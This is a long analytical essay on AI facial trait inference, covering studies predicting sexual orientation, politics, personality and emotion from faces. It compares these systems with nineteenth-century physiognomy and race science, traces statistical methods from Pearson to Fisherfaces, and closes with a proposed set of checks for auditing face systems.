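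Leuner's tests counted against some of the critics' explanations. Head angle had no correlation with sexual orientation, and the models could still predict orientation after Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair. The critics had also photographed themselves with different grooming and camera angles to look more stereotypically gay or straight, and the models classified both versions the same way. But that test used only a handful of portraits, and Leuner had excluded training photographs with the head tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees. Camera angle probably doesn't explain Leuner's results, but it could still have contributed to Wang and Kosinski's.

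Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming plays a part, but reply that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women, and that an outline is hard to change. However, they measured the outline in ordinary photographs, where it also depends on the camera's distance and angle. Leuner leaves open how much of the signal comes from facial shape and how much from presentation. The study that Kosinski and Wang count as a second replication, by a different Wang, emphasises presentation in its title, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022).

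### Political views in controlled photographs

A researcher can photograph people in a laboratory to separate the face from its presentation. Kosinski did this in a study of political views, after studying online pictures.

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used profile pictures of more than a million people. Its model distinguished a liberal from a conservative in 72% of pairs, and in 69% when the two had the same age, sex and ethnicity. Head angle alone gave 58% accuracy and facial expression alone gave 57%. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and were more likely to look surprised. All the features Kosinski could name gave 59% together, compared with 73% for the model on the same Facebook pictures.

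That leaves a large gap, but facial shape may not explain it. The network could also have used lighting, picture quality or grooming details that Kosinski had not listed. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a study of 3,323 Danes, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) got 61% accuracy and found that the predictions were related to how happy people looked and, among women, to attractiveness.

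The laboratory study in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) used photographs of 591 people, mostly young, from a private American university. Participants put on a black T-shirt, removed any jewellery and make-up, and shaved off any facial hair. They pulled their hair back, sat up straight, breathed out and looked into the camera with a neutral expression. The researchers cropped the pictures tightly, turned each into an embedding of 256 numbers, and predicted each person's score on a political questionnaire using a model trained on all the other participants.

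The predictions still had a correlation of 0.22 with the political scores after the effects of age, sex and ethnicity were removed from the scores. This means they accounted for about 5% of the variation in political views. The model's typical error was only 2.4% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone.

To compare this with the online study, one can convert a correlation *r* into the share of liberal–conservative pairs that a model would get right. For two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves with the same spread,

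share of pairs = Φ(√2 × *r* / √(1 − *r*²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Photographs | People | Correlation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online profiles | over 1 million | 0.38 | 72% |
| Laboratory, with controls | 591 | 0.22 | about 63% |
| Politicians' official portraits | 3,401 | 0.13 | about 57% |

The fall from 72% to 63% can't all be due to the removal of shortcuts. The laboratory model had far fewer faces to learn from, which would have made it less accurate anyway.

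As a separate check, Kosinski and colleagues applied the laboratory model to American, British and Canadian legislators. Its predictions were still slightly better than chance, though the correlation for British politicians was only 0.08. This makes it unlikely that the model had picked up a quirk of one university's students or one camera. But they point out that politicians' faces may partly reflect what each party's voters like in a candidate.

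Individual human judges did much worse than the paper's abstract suggests. A single rater's correlation was 0.02, effectively zero. The abstract reports a correlation of 0.21 for human judges, nearly the same as the algorithm's, but that figure comes from the average opinion of 11 raters per face, for the 145 faces that had enough ratings. It was also the highest correlation among the 15 group sizes the researchers tried.

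#### What could still explain the signal

Kosinski and colleagues found no relationship between political views and skin colour, eye colour or software ratings of facial expression. The only clear difference they identified was that conservatives tended to have a larger lower face, which predicted very little on its own.

The researchers recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not. The results were similar for the Caucasian participants alone, but white Americans have varied ancestry too. If people of Irish descent and people of Scandinavian descent differ slightly in both facial features and voting habits, a model could predict politics from ancestry. The researchers also did not control for social class, which may affect both a person's politics and their face, through diet or dental care.

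Kosinski and colleagues suggest three ways in which a link between faces and politics could arise. Genes, hormones or upbringing might affect both. A person's outlook might change their habits and so, eventually, their face. Or other people might wrongly assume that a man with a large jaw is dominant and treat him as if he were until he starts to behave that way, so that his face comes to predict his behaviour.

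*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) accepts that networks find real correlations but argues that their designers and users wrongly treat these as causes. A correlation produced by ancestry, class or other people's expectations may disappear in another country or generation, and it would not mean that the face reveals a fixed inner nature.

### Personality and pay

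Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with MBAs from American business schools to predict their careers. An algorithm from another research team scored each face for five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. That team had trained it on volunteers' photographs and answers to a personality questionnaire. In the original test, the scores' correlations with the volunteers' own answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, so the scores accounted for 2% to 13% of the variation in those answers.

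Guenzel and colleagues found which combination of traits went with higher pay and ranked people by how closely their faces fitted it. In their first job after the MBA, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth. The gap for women was 11.8%. Adjusting for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as blur, glasses and smiling reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women.

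The company that supplied the data estimates pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, not from payslips. The photographs therefore predicted which kinds of job people got, but they could not show whether somebody earned more than a colleague with the same job and experience.

Many of the pictures were also probably taken after the first job they were supposed to predict. The men were about 30 on average when they finished their MBAs, but software judged them to be about 34 in their LinkedIn pictures. This matters because a well-paid man can afford a better photographer. Guenzel and colleagues partly address the problem with student directory pictures of some graduates of leading schools, taken on average eight years earlier. The algorithm gave similar scores to both sets of pictures.

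The older pictures don't rule out that employers respond to faces. Todorov's essay describes research in which people preferred to vote for politicians who looked competent and to invest in people who looked trustworthy. If recruiters prefer applicants who look conscientious, a photograph will predict pay whether or not those applicants work harder. An employer who then hired by the algorithm's scores would be copying earlier recruiters' prejudices and presenting them as measurements of personality.

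Guenzel and colleagues say they are not recommending the method for hiring. They point out that an applicant who worked hard to become more conscientious might get no credit for it, because their face would look the same. In a later version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) add that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits the algorithm infers from their faces, and warn that employers increasingly use such tools for screening. Gizmodo called the study "AI phrenology" and said investigations had found commercial personality tests of this kind extremely unreliable.

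### Reading emotions

Unlike character, emotions affect the face and can change from one minute to the next. Software can detect a scowl quite well without being good at detecting anger.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on whether people usually make a particular face when they feel a particular emotion, whether they make that face only then, and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations. They found that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but are often angry without scowling and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. They concluded that nobody can confidently infer an emotion from facial movements alone.

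The McGill Office for Science and Society describes a proposal from a 2021 conference to point a webcam at employees all day and report their emotions to their employer. Suppose an employee is angry for 24 minutes of an eight-hour day and scowls for half of that time. She also scowls for 10% of the other 456 minutes, while reading or thinking. Even software that detected every scowl perfectly would report about 58 minutes of anger if it treated each scowl as anger, and she would be angry for only 12 of those minutes.

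Culture can affect even how people describe a face. Western readers disagreed with Wu and Zhang's Chinese colleagues about whether the same averaged faces were smiling. A company that trains its software on labels from only one group treats that group's view as correct.

### When the trait is rare

Most of the alerts from the gym's camera on a busy street were false, because few passers-by were on the watchlist. A rare trait causes the same problem. Suppose a system has a sensitivity, or true positive rate, of 89.5% and a specificity of 89.5%, meaning that it clears 89.5% of the people who don't have the trait. If *p* is the share of the population with the trait, then

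share of flagged people who have the trait = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

In a population of 100,000 where 1% have the trait, the system flags 895 of the 1,000 people who have it and 10,395 of the 99,000 who don't. Only about 8% of the 11,290 people it flags have the trait.

| Share of people with the trait | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|
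| 39% (the mix in Wu and Zhang's photographs) | 85% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

Wu and Zhang made a similar calculation to calm their critics, using a Chinese crime rate of 0.36% and their network's false alarm rate of 7%. They concluded that a man the network flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of breaking the law, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of their method. They still assumed that the network would be as accurate on the street as on their photographs, which is unlikely if it relied on differences between ID portraits and photos from company websites.

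A system with low precision can still do harm. In the example of a trait that 1% of people have, flagged people are eight times as likely as average to have it, which may be enough for a government willing to punish innocent people. A user can also get higher precision by looking only at the highest scores. In an example from Kosinski and Wang, their model ranked 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using five photographs of each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, and of the top 10, nine were.

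### Is it a warning or a recipe?

Kosinski and Wang defend their study as a warning about privacy. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski said he became interested in faces after finding that people's Facebook likes reveal more about them than they realise. The two say they combined publicly available software with publicly visible photographs rather than building a new tool, and they believed companies and governments already knew what was possible. Leuner, who shares their concern, writes that homosexuality or homosexual acts carried the death penalty in at least eight countries.

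On this view, the shortcuts hardly matter, because gay men are in danger if a government can identify them by their glasses and the way they hold a phone, regardless of the shape of their jaws. Kosinski and Wang add that people make many grooming choices unconsciously and would find them hard to hide. Kosinski and colleagues extend the argument to politics, on the grounds that nobody can easily change the features that remain in a laboratory photograph.

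Todorov thinks such claims could encourage repressive governments to try the technology. He also argues that the study showed only that software can identify openly gay people from pictures they chose to post. This seriously limits the study's value as a privacy warning, because the people in most danger are those who hide their sexual orientation, and they may avoid the styles of dress and grooming that helped the model. Neither Wang and Kosinski nor Leuner tested such people, and it would be hard to do so ethically. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, similarly complain that such studies strip the social context from something inherently social.

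Kosinski and Wang are right that shortcuts can threaten privacy. But they also write that modern science supports the physiognomists' main claim, which they take to be that character is to some extent visible in the face. That claim is much weaker than the one physiognomists acted on. Lavater and Lombroso judged individuals, and a correlation of 0.22 gives no basis for doing that.

### Products

Companies have sold face reading anyway. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, the Israeli start-up Faception offers software to pick out terrorists, professional poker players and people with a high IQ. If ten people in a crowd of a million were terrorists, a system as accurate as the one in the example above would flag about nine of them, along with 105,000 other people. HireVue, an American company that runs video interviews for employers, announced in 2021 that it was dropping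 facial analysis of applicants.

Some phone apps also give personality readings. Jonathan Jarry, who wrote the McGill article, tried a free one that told him he was a "bear", with a "choleric-melancholic temperament" and a jawline that showed long-term commitment. He then took another photograph with the same clothes, background and lighting, but smiled, and the app called him a horse and gave him a different temperament.

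## How far does the comparison with nineteenth-century race science hold?

The app that called Jonathan Jarry a bear, and then a horse, did much the same as the ancient *Physiognomica*, which also judges people by their resemblance to animals. The comparison is less clear for a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face. Critics who say that facial recognition revives race science often mean both software that judges people by their faces and software that identifies them, but an argument against one may not work against the other.

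### Stark and Hutson's argument

Stark and Hutson make the fullest case for the comparison in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to "infer or create hierarchies of" a person's body composition, protected class status (such as race or gender), perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes, based on their body or behaviour. They call physiognomic logic "intrinsic to the technical mechanism of computer vision applied to humans". Their argument has five steps.

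1. Computer vision turns an image into numbers and uses statistics to infer things the image does not directly show.
2. Physiognomists also start from what they can see of a person and infer what they can't see, such as character.
3. Software that only detects faces already makes an inference like this, because it has to decide whether a patch of pixels is a face.
4. If face detection is crudely physiognomic, software that infers more than that from people's bodies must be physiognomic too.
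5. The fault therefore lies in the method itself, and better data cannot remove it.

This argument is too broad, because almost all perception involves inferring the unseen from the seen. A doctor does it when she notices yellow skin and suspects liver disease, and so does a man who recognises his brother across a street. Physiognomists went wrong by inferring character from the face without good evidence that the face shows it. A face detector is used to infer only that a face is in front of the camera, which anyone nearby can check.

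Stark and Hutson add that it is degrading when a machine fails to detect someone's face. It can be, especially if the machine detects everyone else's. But a better detector would remove that harm, whereas a better method of tracing shadows would not have let Lavater judge character from a profile.

They expect critics to accuse them of lumping harmless tools with harmful ones. They reply that many common technologies implicitly rely on physiognomic principles, and they suggest a continuum, with face detection at the implicit end and face analysis often at the explicit end. A continuum makes sense for systems that differ in degree, so face detection belongs on this one only if every inference from a body is a small step towards judging character, and they don't show that it is.

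Their last step is much stronger when limited to trait inference. They write that subjecting everyone to physiognomy equally would miss the point. Even if a criminality detector had the same false positive rate for every race, it would still label people as criminals because of their faces.

### A phone, an age check and a hiring score

A phone that unlocks by checking its owner's face infers none of the things on Stark and Hutson's list, yet they call facial recognition a subclass of physiognomic AI. In a footnote, they describe physiognomic AI as "largely non-biometric" because its purpose is not to identify a specific individual, which would exclude the phone. The National Library of Medicine also groups identification with the inference of emotions and health, as part of an "age-old pursuit" of learning about people's inner workings, although identifying a person does not require knowing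 anything about their inner workings.

This confusion matters when something goes wrong. Stark and Hutson write that physiognomic AI has already led to mistaken arrests of Black people, and cite a newspaper report about a man whom police arrested after a false match. The police mistook him for a particular thief; they didn't arrest him for looking like a criminal. Checking where he had been might have prevented his arrest, but rejecting physiognomy would not have.

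Matching is nonetheless linked to physiognomy. Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, points out that Wang and Kosinski's study of sexual orientation relied on VGG-Face, a network built for facial recognition that turns each face into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. An organisation that holds embeddings for matching could add its own labels and use them to make similar inferences.

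The definition does not make clear whether an age estimator counts. "Infer or create hierarchies of" could mean that a system must involve a hierarchy, or that inferring a protected status is enough. Stark and Hutson explicitly include software that categorises people by race or gender, so they probably intend the broader meaning. An age estimator would then count, because age is a protected status in American law.

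One of their examples is a Canadian shopping-centre company that used cameras to infer customers' ages and genders. Shoppers could reasonably object to that as an invasion of privacy, but the comparison with race science is weaker for age estimates. Faces change with age, a birth certificate can show whether an estimate was right, and estimating someone's age doesn't judge their character. The comparison would fit much better if the company used software from Faception, which says it can tell from a face whether a shopper is a compulsive buyer.

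A race classifier is closer to nineteenth-century race science than an age estimator is. Race has no equivalent of a birth date to check the classifier's output against, and Morton also began by sorting people into races.

Inclusive.hr claims to judge how "adventurous", "cultured" and "resourceful" job applicants are from a 30-second recording of their face and voice. In the 1870s the American phrenologist Lorenzo Niles Fowler similarly told lecture audiences that phrenology would help them choose servants. He also said that people had often asked him to assess enslaved people in the market. In 1852 the newspaper editor Horace Greeley argued that railways would have fewer accidents if they selected trainmen by phrenology. Like the customers of a modern hiring company, these employers wanted to judge a stranger's character quickly and had no good evidence that the method worked.

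Stark and Hutson's broad definition is useful here. When HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces in 2021, it said it would continue to analyse their intonation and behaviour. A definition limited to faces would no longer cover the product, although the company would still infer applicants' suitability from outward signs.

### Is "phrenology" a useful accusation?

In an essay for Aeon, reprinted by The Next Web as *What facial recognition and the racist pseudoscience of phrenology have in common* (2021), the philosopher Catherine Stinson thinks critics should be more specific about what they mean when they call an algorithm phrenology. They may mean that it doesn't work, or that it would be wrong to use even if it did. A developer can answer the first complaint with better accuracy figures, but not the second.

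The history of phrenology doesn't show which complaint critics have in mind, because many people rejected phrenology for reasons that few would accept today. Some thought it heretical to place different mental functions in different parts of the brain, since Christians believed the soul was undivided. The French physician Jean Pierre Flourens damaged the brains of rabbits and pigeons and concluded that mental functions were spread throughout the brain. Later scientists discredited his results, and neuroscientists now commonly assume that particular brain circuits have particular functions. Stinson also says that people at the time did not consider it a serious moral problem to judge intellect from the size and shape of the head.

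An excerpt from Stinson's essay, published by Bunk as *Algorithms Associating Appearance and Criminality Have a Dark Past*, appears under a summary that calls analogies with phrenology "a dead-end". The essay is milder. Stinson draws such analogies herself, and compares Wu and Zhang's criminality study with Galton's composites. She objects to people who use "phrenology" as an insult without explaining what is wrong with the work they are criticizing.

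She shows how to do better in her criticism of that study. Police, judges and juries all form impressions of a suspect, which can affect whether the suspect is convicted. If jurors are more willing to convict men with heavy jaws, a network trained on convictions will associate heavy jaws with criminality. This explanation identifies a specific fault, which a developer who disagrees has to address.

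Stinson also argues that there is probably nothing to find, because so many people have looked for links between the face and crime, or between skull size, race and intelligence, and failed. Those failures are reasonable evidence against the links they tested, but they aren't conclusive about every trait, since the laboratory study of political views found a weak signal that Galton could not have detected with a camera. Her moral argument doesn't depend on past failures. She compares physiognomy with cold fusion, which scientists have also largely abandoned. People who keep working on cold fusion mostly waste their own time, but a failed criminality detector can harm people whom the police already watch too closely.

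### What the old physiognomists could not do

Goldenfein is more interested in what has changed. Galton saw no criminal type in his composites, which was a setback for his theory because he was relying on what people could see. Wu and Zhang reported that the difference between their two groups was not apparent to the eye or from simple distances between facial features, and took this as a reason to use a neural network. A failure to see any difference no longer counts against the theory, because its defenders can say that only a computer can detect one.

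Some early software automated a physiognomist's scheme. Goldenfein describes a 2006 system that used distances and angles to sort faces into Lavater's 32 classes. A modern network doesn't need such a scheme, because training selects the features.

Goldenfein thinks the researchers' attitude to theory has changed too. Lombroso had a theory of why criminals looked as they did, and others could argue with it. Many current researchers are content to report a correlation between faces and a trait without a settled explanation of its cause. Goldenfein argues that the lack of an accepted theory helps this research continue. Disproving one explanation does not disprove the correlation, and the next researcher can offer another or none.

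He also describes a shift from "approximation" to "revelation". A company that profiles customers by what they buy is using an approximation, and a customer can complain that the profile misrepresents her. If a company believes that her face reveals what she is really like, her own account becomes less important and may even look like an attempt to hide the truth.

Goldenfein expects such systems to spread whether or not they are accurate. He cites the criminologist Nicole Rafter, who argued that phrenology mattered less for its errors than for persuading people to look for measurable causes of crime. He worries that fairness research could help these systems spread, because companies respond to evidence of bias by improving their products. That risk is real for trait inference, but accuracy and criticism do sometimes matter. HireVue's decision, for example, came alongside the results of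 an audit, after a rights group had filed a federal complaint.

None of this removes people from the process. As Goldenfein acknowledges, they still choose the images and decide what counts as a correct answer.

### Does a learned model assert a hierarchy?

The most important difference between the old science and the new systems is that the old scientists were committed to a ranking of races. Morton stated his before he presented any measurements, and Broca kept his when the measurements contradicted it. A neural network has no beliefs about races, and its developers may have no theory about them either.

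There is good reason to reject most of the comparison for face matching. Nobody programs the software to confuse West African women with one another. When it confuses two women, it misidentifies one of them but attributes no inner quality to either. The errors also depend on who made the software, so they don't reflect a natural racial hierarchy. NIST found, for example, that several Chinese algorithms did well with East Asian faces.

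The difference helps developers of trait inference much less, because they choose what the model should predict and where the labels come from. Suppose two ethnic groups each have 10,000 members, 500 of whom have stolen something. Police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, so courts convict 200 of its thieves but only 50 of the other group's. A developer trains a model to predict convictions from faces. If a face reveals a person's ethnic group but nothing else relevant to conviction, the most accurate model will assign a 2% risk of conviction to everyone in the heavily policed group and 0.5% to everyone in the other.

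| | Heavily policed group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who have stolen | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| People with a conviction | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Risk score for each member | 2% | 0.5% |

The model rates members of one group as four times as risky as the other, although both groups steal equally often. A test against court records would show that its scores were right on average. The model has reproduced a ranking that the police and courts created, even though nobody has asserted that one group is worse.

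A score can also rank people without a theory behind it. An employer who interviews only the applicants with the highest personality scores has ranked them, even if everyone involved believes in equality. Good intentions don't distinguish the two periods either. According to Stark and Hutson, many phrenologists considered themselves progressive and hoped their science would help reform criminals and improve schools.

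Finally, the people who use a model may mistake its patterns for facts about nature. Stark and Hutson take an account of this mistake from the legal scholar Pierre Schlag. A phrenologist noticed that some people behaved kindly, called this "Benevolence", and then treated benevolence as a faculty in the brain that caused the behaviour. A personality score may also begin as a summary of volunteers' questionnaire answers and end up as an explanation of why an applicant would be bad at a job. Wu and Zhang's model included no theory of crime, but according to The Next Web, they wrote in reply to critics that being a criminal requires "a host of abnormal (outlier) personal traits".

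### Pearson's coefficient of racial likeness

Modern researchers share their reliance on data and statistics with some earlier race scientists. Morton can fairly be described as starting with a ranking and looking for measurements to support it, but in the early twentieth century some of the leading race scientists were statisticians who wanted to remove human judgement.

The historian Clever (2020), in *The Lives and Afterlives of Skulls*, describes how Karl Pearson and his colleagues in London tried to do this. Anthropologists had often classified skulls by looking at them with a "trained eye". Pearson thought this was unscientific and wanted formulas to do as much of the classifying as possible. In the 1920s he developed the coefficient of racial likeness, which combined dozens of measurements of two sets of skulls into one number. In a simplified form,

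coefficient = average over all measurements of [ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × (difference between the two means)² / *s*² ] − 1

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of skulls in the two sets and *s* is the standard deviation, which shows how much a measurement typically varies within a population. Two random samples from the same population should give a coefficient near zero. Pearson (1928), in *The application of the coefficient of racial likeness*, treated a value below 3.0 as a sign that two sets probably came from one population. This works rather like a match threshold, except that it concerns whether two groups of skulls belong together, not whether two photographs show the same person.

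The coefficient was seriously flawed because it increased with sample size even when the differences between two sets of skulls stayed the same. Suppose the means of two sets differ by half a standard deviation on every measurement. With 20 skulls in each set, the coefficient is 10 × 0.25 − 1 = 1.5, so the two sets pass as one population. With 100 skulls in each, it is 50 × 0.25 − 1 = 11.5, and they look like different populations. Pearson's colleagues later used a "reduced" coefficient that adjusted for sample size.

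For lack of data, they also treated the measurements as uncorrelated and assumed that every race was equally variable. They took the standard deviations from about 1,800 Egyptian skulls and used them for everybody. A police force that sets a single match threshold relies on a similar assumption, that strangers' similarity scores are distributed in the same way in every group. NIST's tests show that these distributions often differ between groups.

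#### A formula with no ladder

Pearson had earlier described races as "civilised" or "primitive". By the 1920s he and his colleagues were more likely to call two races "associated" or "divergent", and they drew diagrams that connected similar groups with lines and placed no group at the top. Some of their results contradicted accepted racial theories. Elisabeth Kitson, for example, found that the coefficient grouped together African skulls from places hundreds of miles apart, and concluded that there was no sharp distinction between western, eastern and southern Africans.

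So at least some race scientists could also have said that they were reporting patterns, not asserting a hierarchy. But they had sorted the skulls into races before applying the coefficient, and they interpreted the results through racial theories. Geoffrey Morant, another of Pearson's colleagues, studied 32 Tibetan skulls and found that one group of them resembled skulls of the Moriori, from islands east of New Zealand. He suggested that a "fundamental primitive human type" had once spread across the world and survived in remote places. The coefficient measured how similar the skulls were in size and shape, which could not show that anyone was primitive.

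Morant later used his measurements to argue against Nazi racial theories. Clever points out that even then he and his colleagues never questioned the existence of races. They had removed much of the judgement from comparing skulls, but the labels given to the skulls still depended on it.

### Mahalanobis's distance

Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, a physics professor in Calcutta, was among the first to use Pearson's coefficient. He had already analysed the heights of men in the city's Anglo-Indian community in *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta* (1922). In 1936 he published a measure of distance that, unlike Pearson's coefficient, took account of correlations between measurements.

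Correlations matter because large heads tend to be both long and broad. Suppose the correlation between length and breadth is 0.6. Skull A is one standard deviation above average in both, so it is simply fairly large. Skull B is one standard deviation longer than average but one standard deviation narrower, which is a much more unusual combination. Both skulls are the same straight-line distance from the average.

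For two measurements, Mahalanobis's distance *D* is given by

*D*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

where *a* and *b* are the differences from the average in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation. For skull A, *D*² is (1 − 1.2 + 1) / 0.64 = 1.25. For skull B, it is (1 + 1.2 + 1) / 0.64 = 5.

| Skull | Length | Breadth | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
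| A | +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 1.41 | 2.24 |

Skull B is twice as far from the average as skull A. If the correlation were zero, the two distances would be equal again.

The same idea works for any number of measurements. *Improving VisNet for Object Recognition* (2025), which uses the distance in software that recognises objects, gives the general formula as

*D* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

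Here *x* is the list of measurements for one object and *μ* is the list of averages for the group. *Σ*, the covariance matrix, is a table of how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, *Σ*⁻¹, makes a difference count less if it follows the group's usual pattern and more if it goes against that pattern. The superscript T means the first list is written as a row, so the multiplication produces a single number.

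According to *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013), allowing for correlations removes a potential source of bias. This means statistical bias, such as counting one difference in overall size several times because it affects several measurements. The formula doesn't correct racial bias in the choice of groups, and it calculates the distance between two badly chosen groups of skulls as precisely as the distance between two well-chosen ones.

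### From skulls to faces

The English statistician Ronald Fisher approached the problem from the other direction. He wanted to know which combination of measurements best separates groups that already have labels. His method, linear discriminant analysis, gives each measurement a weight and adds them up:

score = *λ*₁*x*₁ + *λ*₂*x*₂ + *λ*₃*x*₃ + …

It chooses the weights that make the following ratio as large as possible:

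(difference between the groups' average scores) / (standard deviation of scores within the groups)

Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, explains that Fisher introduced discriminant analysis in 1936 with measurements of 50 iris flowers from each of three species. A later version of the method correctly classifies 148 of the 150 flowers using the length and width of their petals and sepals. But Fisher's biographer Joan Fisher Box explained the method's most direct use with the example of deciding whether a newly found skull belongs to population A or population B. Fisher's colleagues used the method to tell male from female Egyptian jawbones and to study how Egyptian skulls had changed over time.

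Fisher's and Mahalanobis's methods are closely related. If two groups have the same spread and a researcher draws the line halfway between their average scores, Fisher's method puts a new skull in whichever group is nearer by Mahalanobis's distance.

In 1997 the engineers Peter Belhumeur, João Hespanha and David Kriegman applied Fisher's method to photographs and called the result Fisherfaces. They treated each person as a separate group and used the method to find combinations of pixels that differed a lot between people but little between photographs of the same person. This made changes in lighting or expression less likely to cause mistakes.

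Today's matching software usually relies on neural networks and simpler measures of similarity, such as the angle between two embeddings. But the triplet loss, which pulls photographs of the same person together and pushes other people's away, has much the same aim as Fisher's ratio. Mardia describes discriminant analysis as an integral part of supervised learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from labelled examples.

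Facial recognition descends from the measurement of skulls, but the labels changed in an important way. Pearson's colleagues compared races, whereas the developers of Fisherfaces separated individuals. Developers of trait inference use similar mathematics but again sort people into types, such as criminals and non-criminals.

### Does the origin of a method matter?

Mahalanobis and his colleagues used his distance measure to compare races, but that is not a reason to reject it. Astronomers now use it to estimate how far away galaxies are, and that calculation doesn't depend on anyone's views on race. *MAHA-z* (2026) describes a method that looks for galaxies whose colours resemble those of a target galaxy. In one illustration, the colours of two galaxies are the same straight-line distance from the target's, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.17 and 2.27, because only the first differs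 from the target in the way that galaxies usually vary. Pearson's coefficient was also used briefly outside anthropology, in a study of silkworms.

A method is valid for a particular purpose if its assumptions hold and independent checks confirm its results, whatever the method's history. Fisher's method is valid for classifying irises because botanists can identify the species in other ways. It would fail as a test of honesty if nobody had a reliable record of who was honest.

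A method's history can still suggest where to look for problems, because people who adopt its mathematics may also inherit old data and categories. Forensic anthropologists use a program called Fordisc to estimate the sex and ancestry of unidentified skeletons from their measurements. *Old Bones in New Databases* traces how one collection of skeletons became part of Fordisc's database to explain why race science still affects the field. In *Understanding Race and Human Variation*, Ousley, Jantz and Freid write that American forensic anthropologists "uncritically accepted" the biological idea of race from earlier anthropologists and used it to identify remains.

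A high success rate would not show that the idea was right, because Fisher's method can separate any two labelled groups whose measurements differ enough, including groups that nobody would call races, such as people born in 1850 and people born in 1950. Separating them does not show whether the labels describe natural kinds, social groups or periods of history.

Clever places a diagram of facial measurements from a 1923 anthropology manual beside one from IBM's Diversity in Faces. Their striking resemblance shows only that both sets of researchers measured similar parts of the face, not that IBM's researchers drew the conclusions of race science from them.

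### Matching, classification and trait inference compared

The table below shows how closely each kind of system resembles nineteenth-century race science, not how much harm it does. Police took Alvi Choudhury into custody after a false match, while the app that assessed Jarry's character only labelled him a horse.

| Point of likeness | Face matching | Face classification | Trait inference |
|---|---|---|---|
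| Turns faces into numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorts people into types | No, it separates individuals | Yes, such as age bands or races | Yes, such as "criminal" or "conscientious" |
| Infers character or ability from the face | No | No, unless someone treats the category as a sign of character | Usually |
| Lacks a good independent check | No, identity records are usually reliable | Age has one; race does not | Often, especially for honesty or criminality |
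| Ranks people by worth or suitability | No, it ranks only similarity to a photograph | Not by itself | Often |
| Applies one group's standard to others | Often, through a single threshold | Often, through the training data and categories | Often, through the training data and labels |
| Lets users mistake a social pattern for nature | Sometimes, if they blame errors on how a group looks | Yes, especially with race and gender | Yes |
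| **Verdict** | **Weak.** It shares statistical tools and can treat groups unequally, but it makes no claim about character. | **Partial.** The comparison is weak for age and stronger for race. | **Strong.** It repeats the central inference from face to character, usually without the old theory of racial hierarchy. |

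## What should an audit of a face system check, and when should the system be banned instead?

An auditor who starts by comparing error rates between groups assumes that the system measures something. That assumption is safe for a phone that recognises its owner, but it is the most doubtful part of the case for software that scores a job applicant's honesty. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call this the "functionality assumption" in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* and point out that critics of AI often make it too. Audits of hiring tools, for example, mostly check whether a tool selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely mention whether anyone has validated its predictions.

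Morton's skull studies are a good reason not to start an audit with measurement accuracy. An auditor who checked only his later measurements would have passed him, even though they did not support his ranking of races by intelligence.

### Six checks, in order

| Check | Evidence that would pass | Evidence that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the claimed quality exist, and can a face show it? | Scores that predict an independent record of the quality well enough for the decision | Agreement only with people's impressions, or a link too weak to judge an individual by |
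| 2. Where do the labels come from? | Records of the quality itself, such as birth certificates for age | A poor stand-in, such as arrests for crime |
| 3. Does the model rely on shortcuts? | Accuracy that holds for new people, all photographed in the same way | Accuracy that disappears when everyone has the same pose, lighting and expression |
| 4. Do errors differ by group at the threshold in use? | Error rates for each group, from enough people to rule out a harmful gap | A harmful gap, or a test too small to find one |
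| 5. Whom do users scan? | Records of who gets scanned and who is on the watchlist, with good reasons for any imbalance | No records, or cameras aimed mainly at one group without a good reason |
| 6. What happens after an output? | Staff who look for other evidence, record mistakes and can overrule the software | Staff who act on the score alone |

If a system fails the first check, the auditor can stop, because equal error rates and careful staff can't make a face show something it doesn't. A system that fails one of the other checks may be worth repairing, although its owner may have to switch it off in the meantime.

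### What counts as evidence of the quality?

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) assess software with the methods social scientists use to test their own measurements. They distinguish a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from what someone measures in its place. For example, honesty is a construct, and a score from a video interview is an attempt to measure it.

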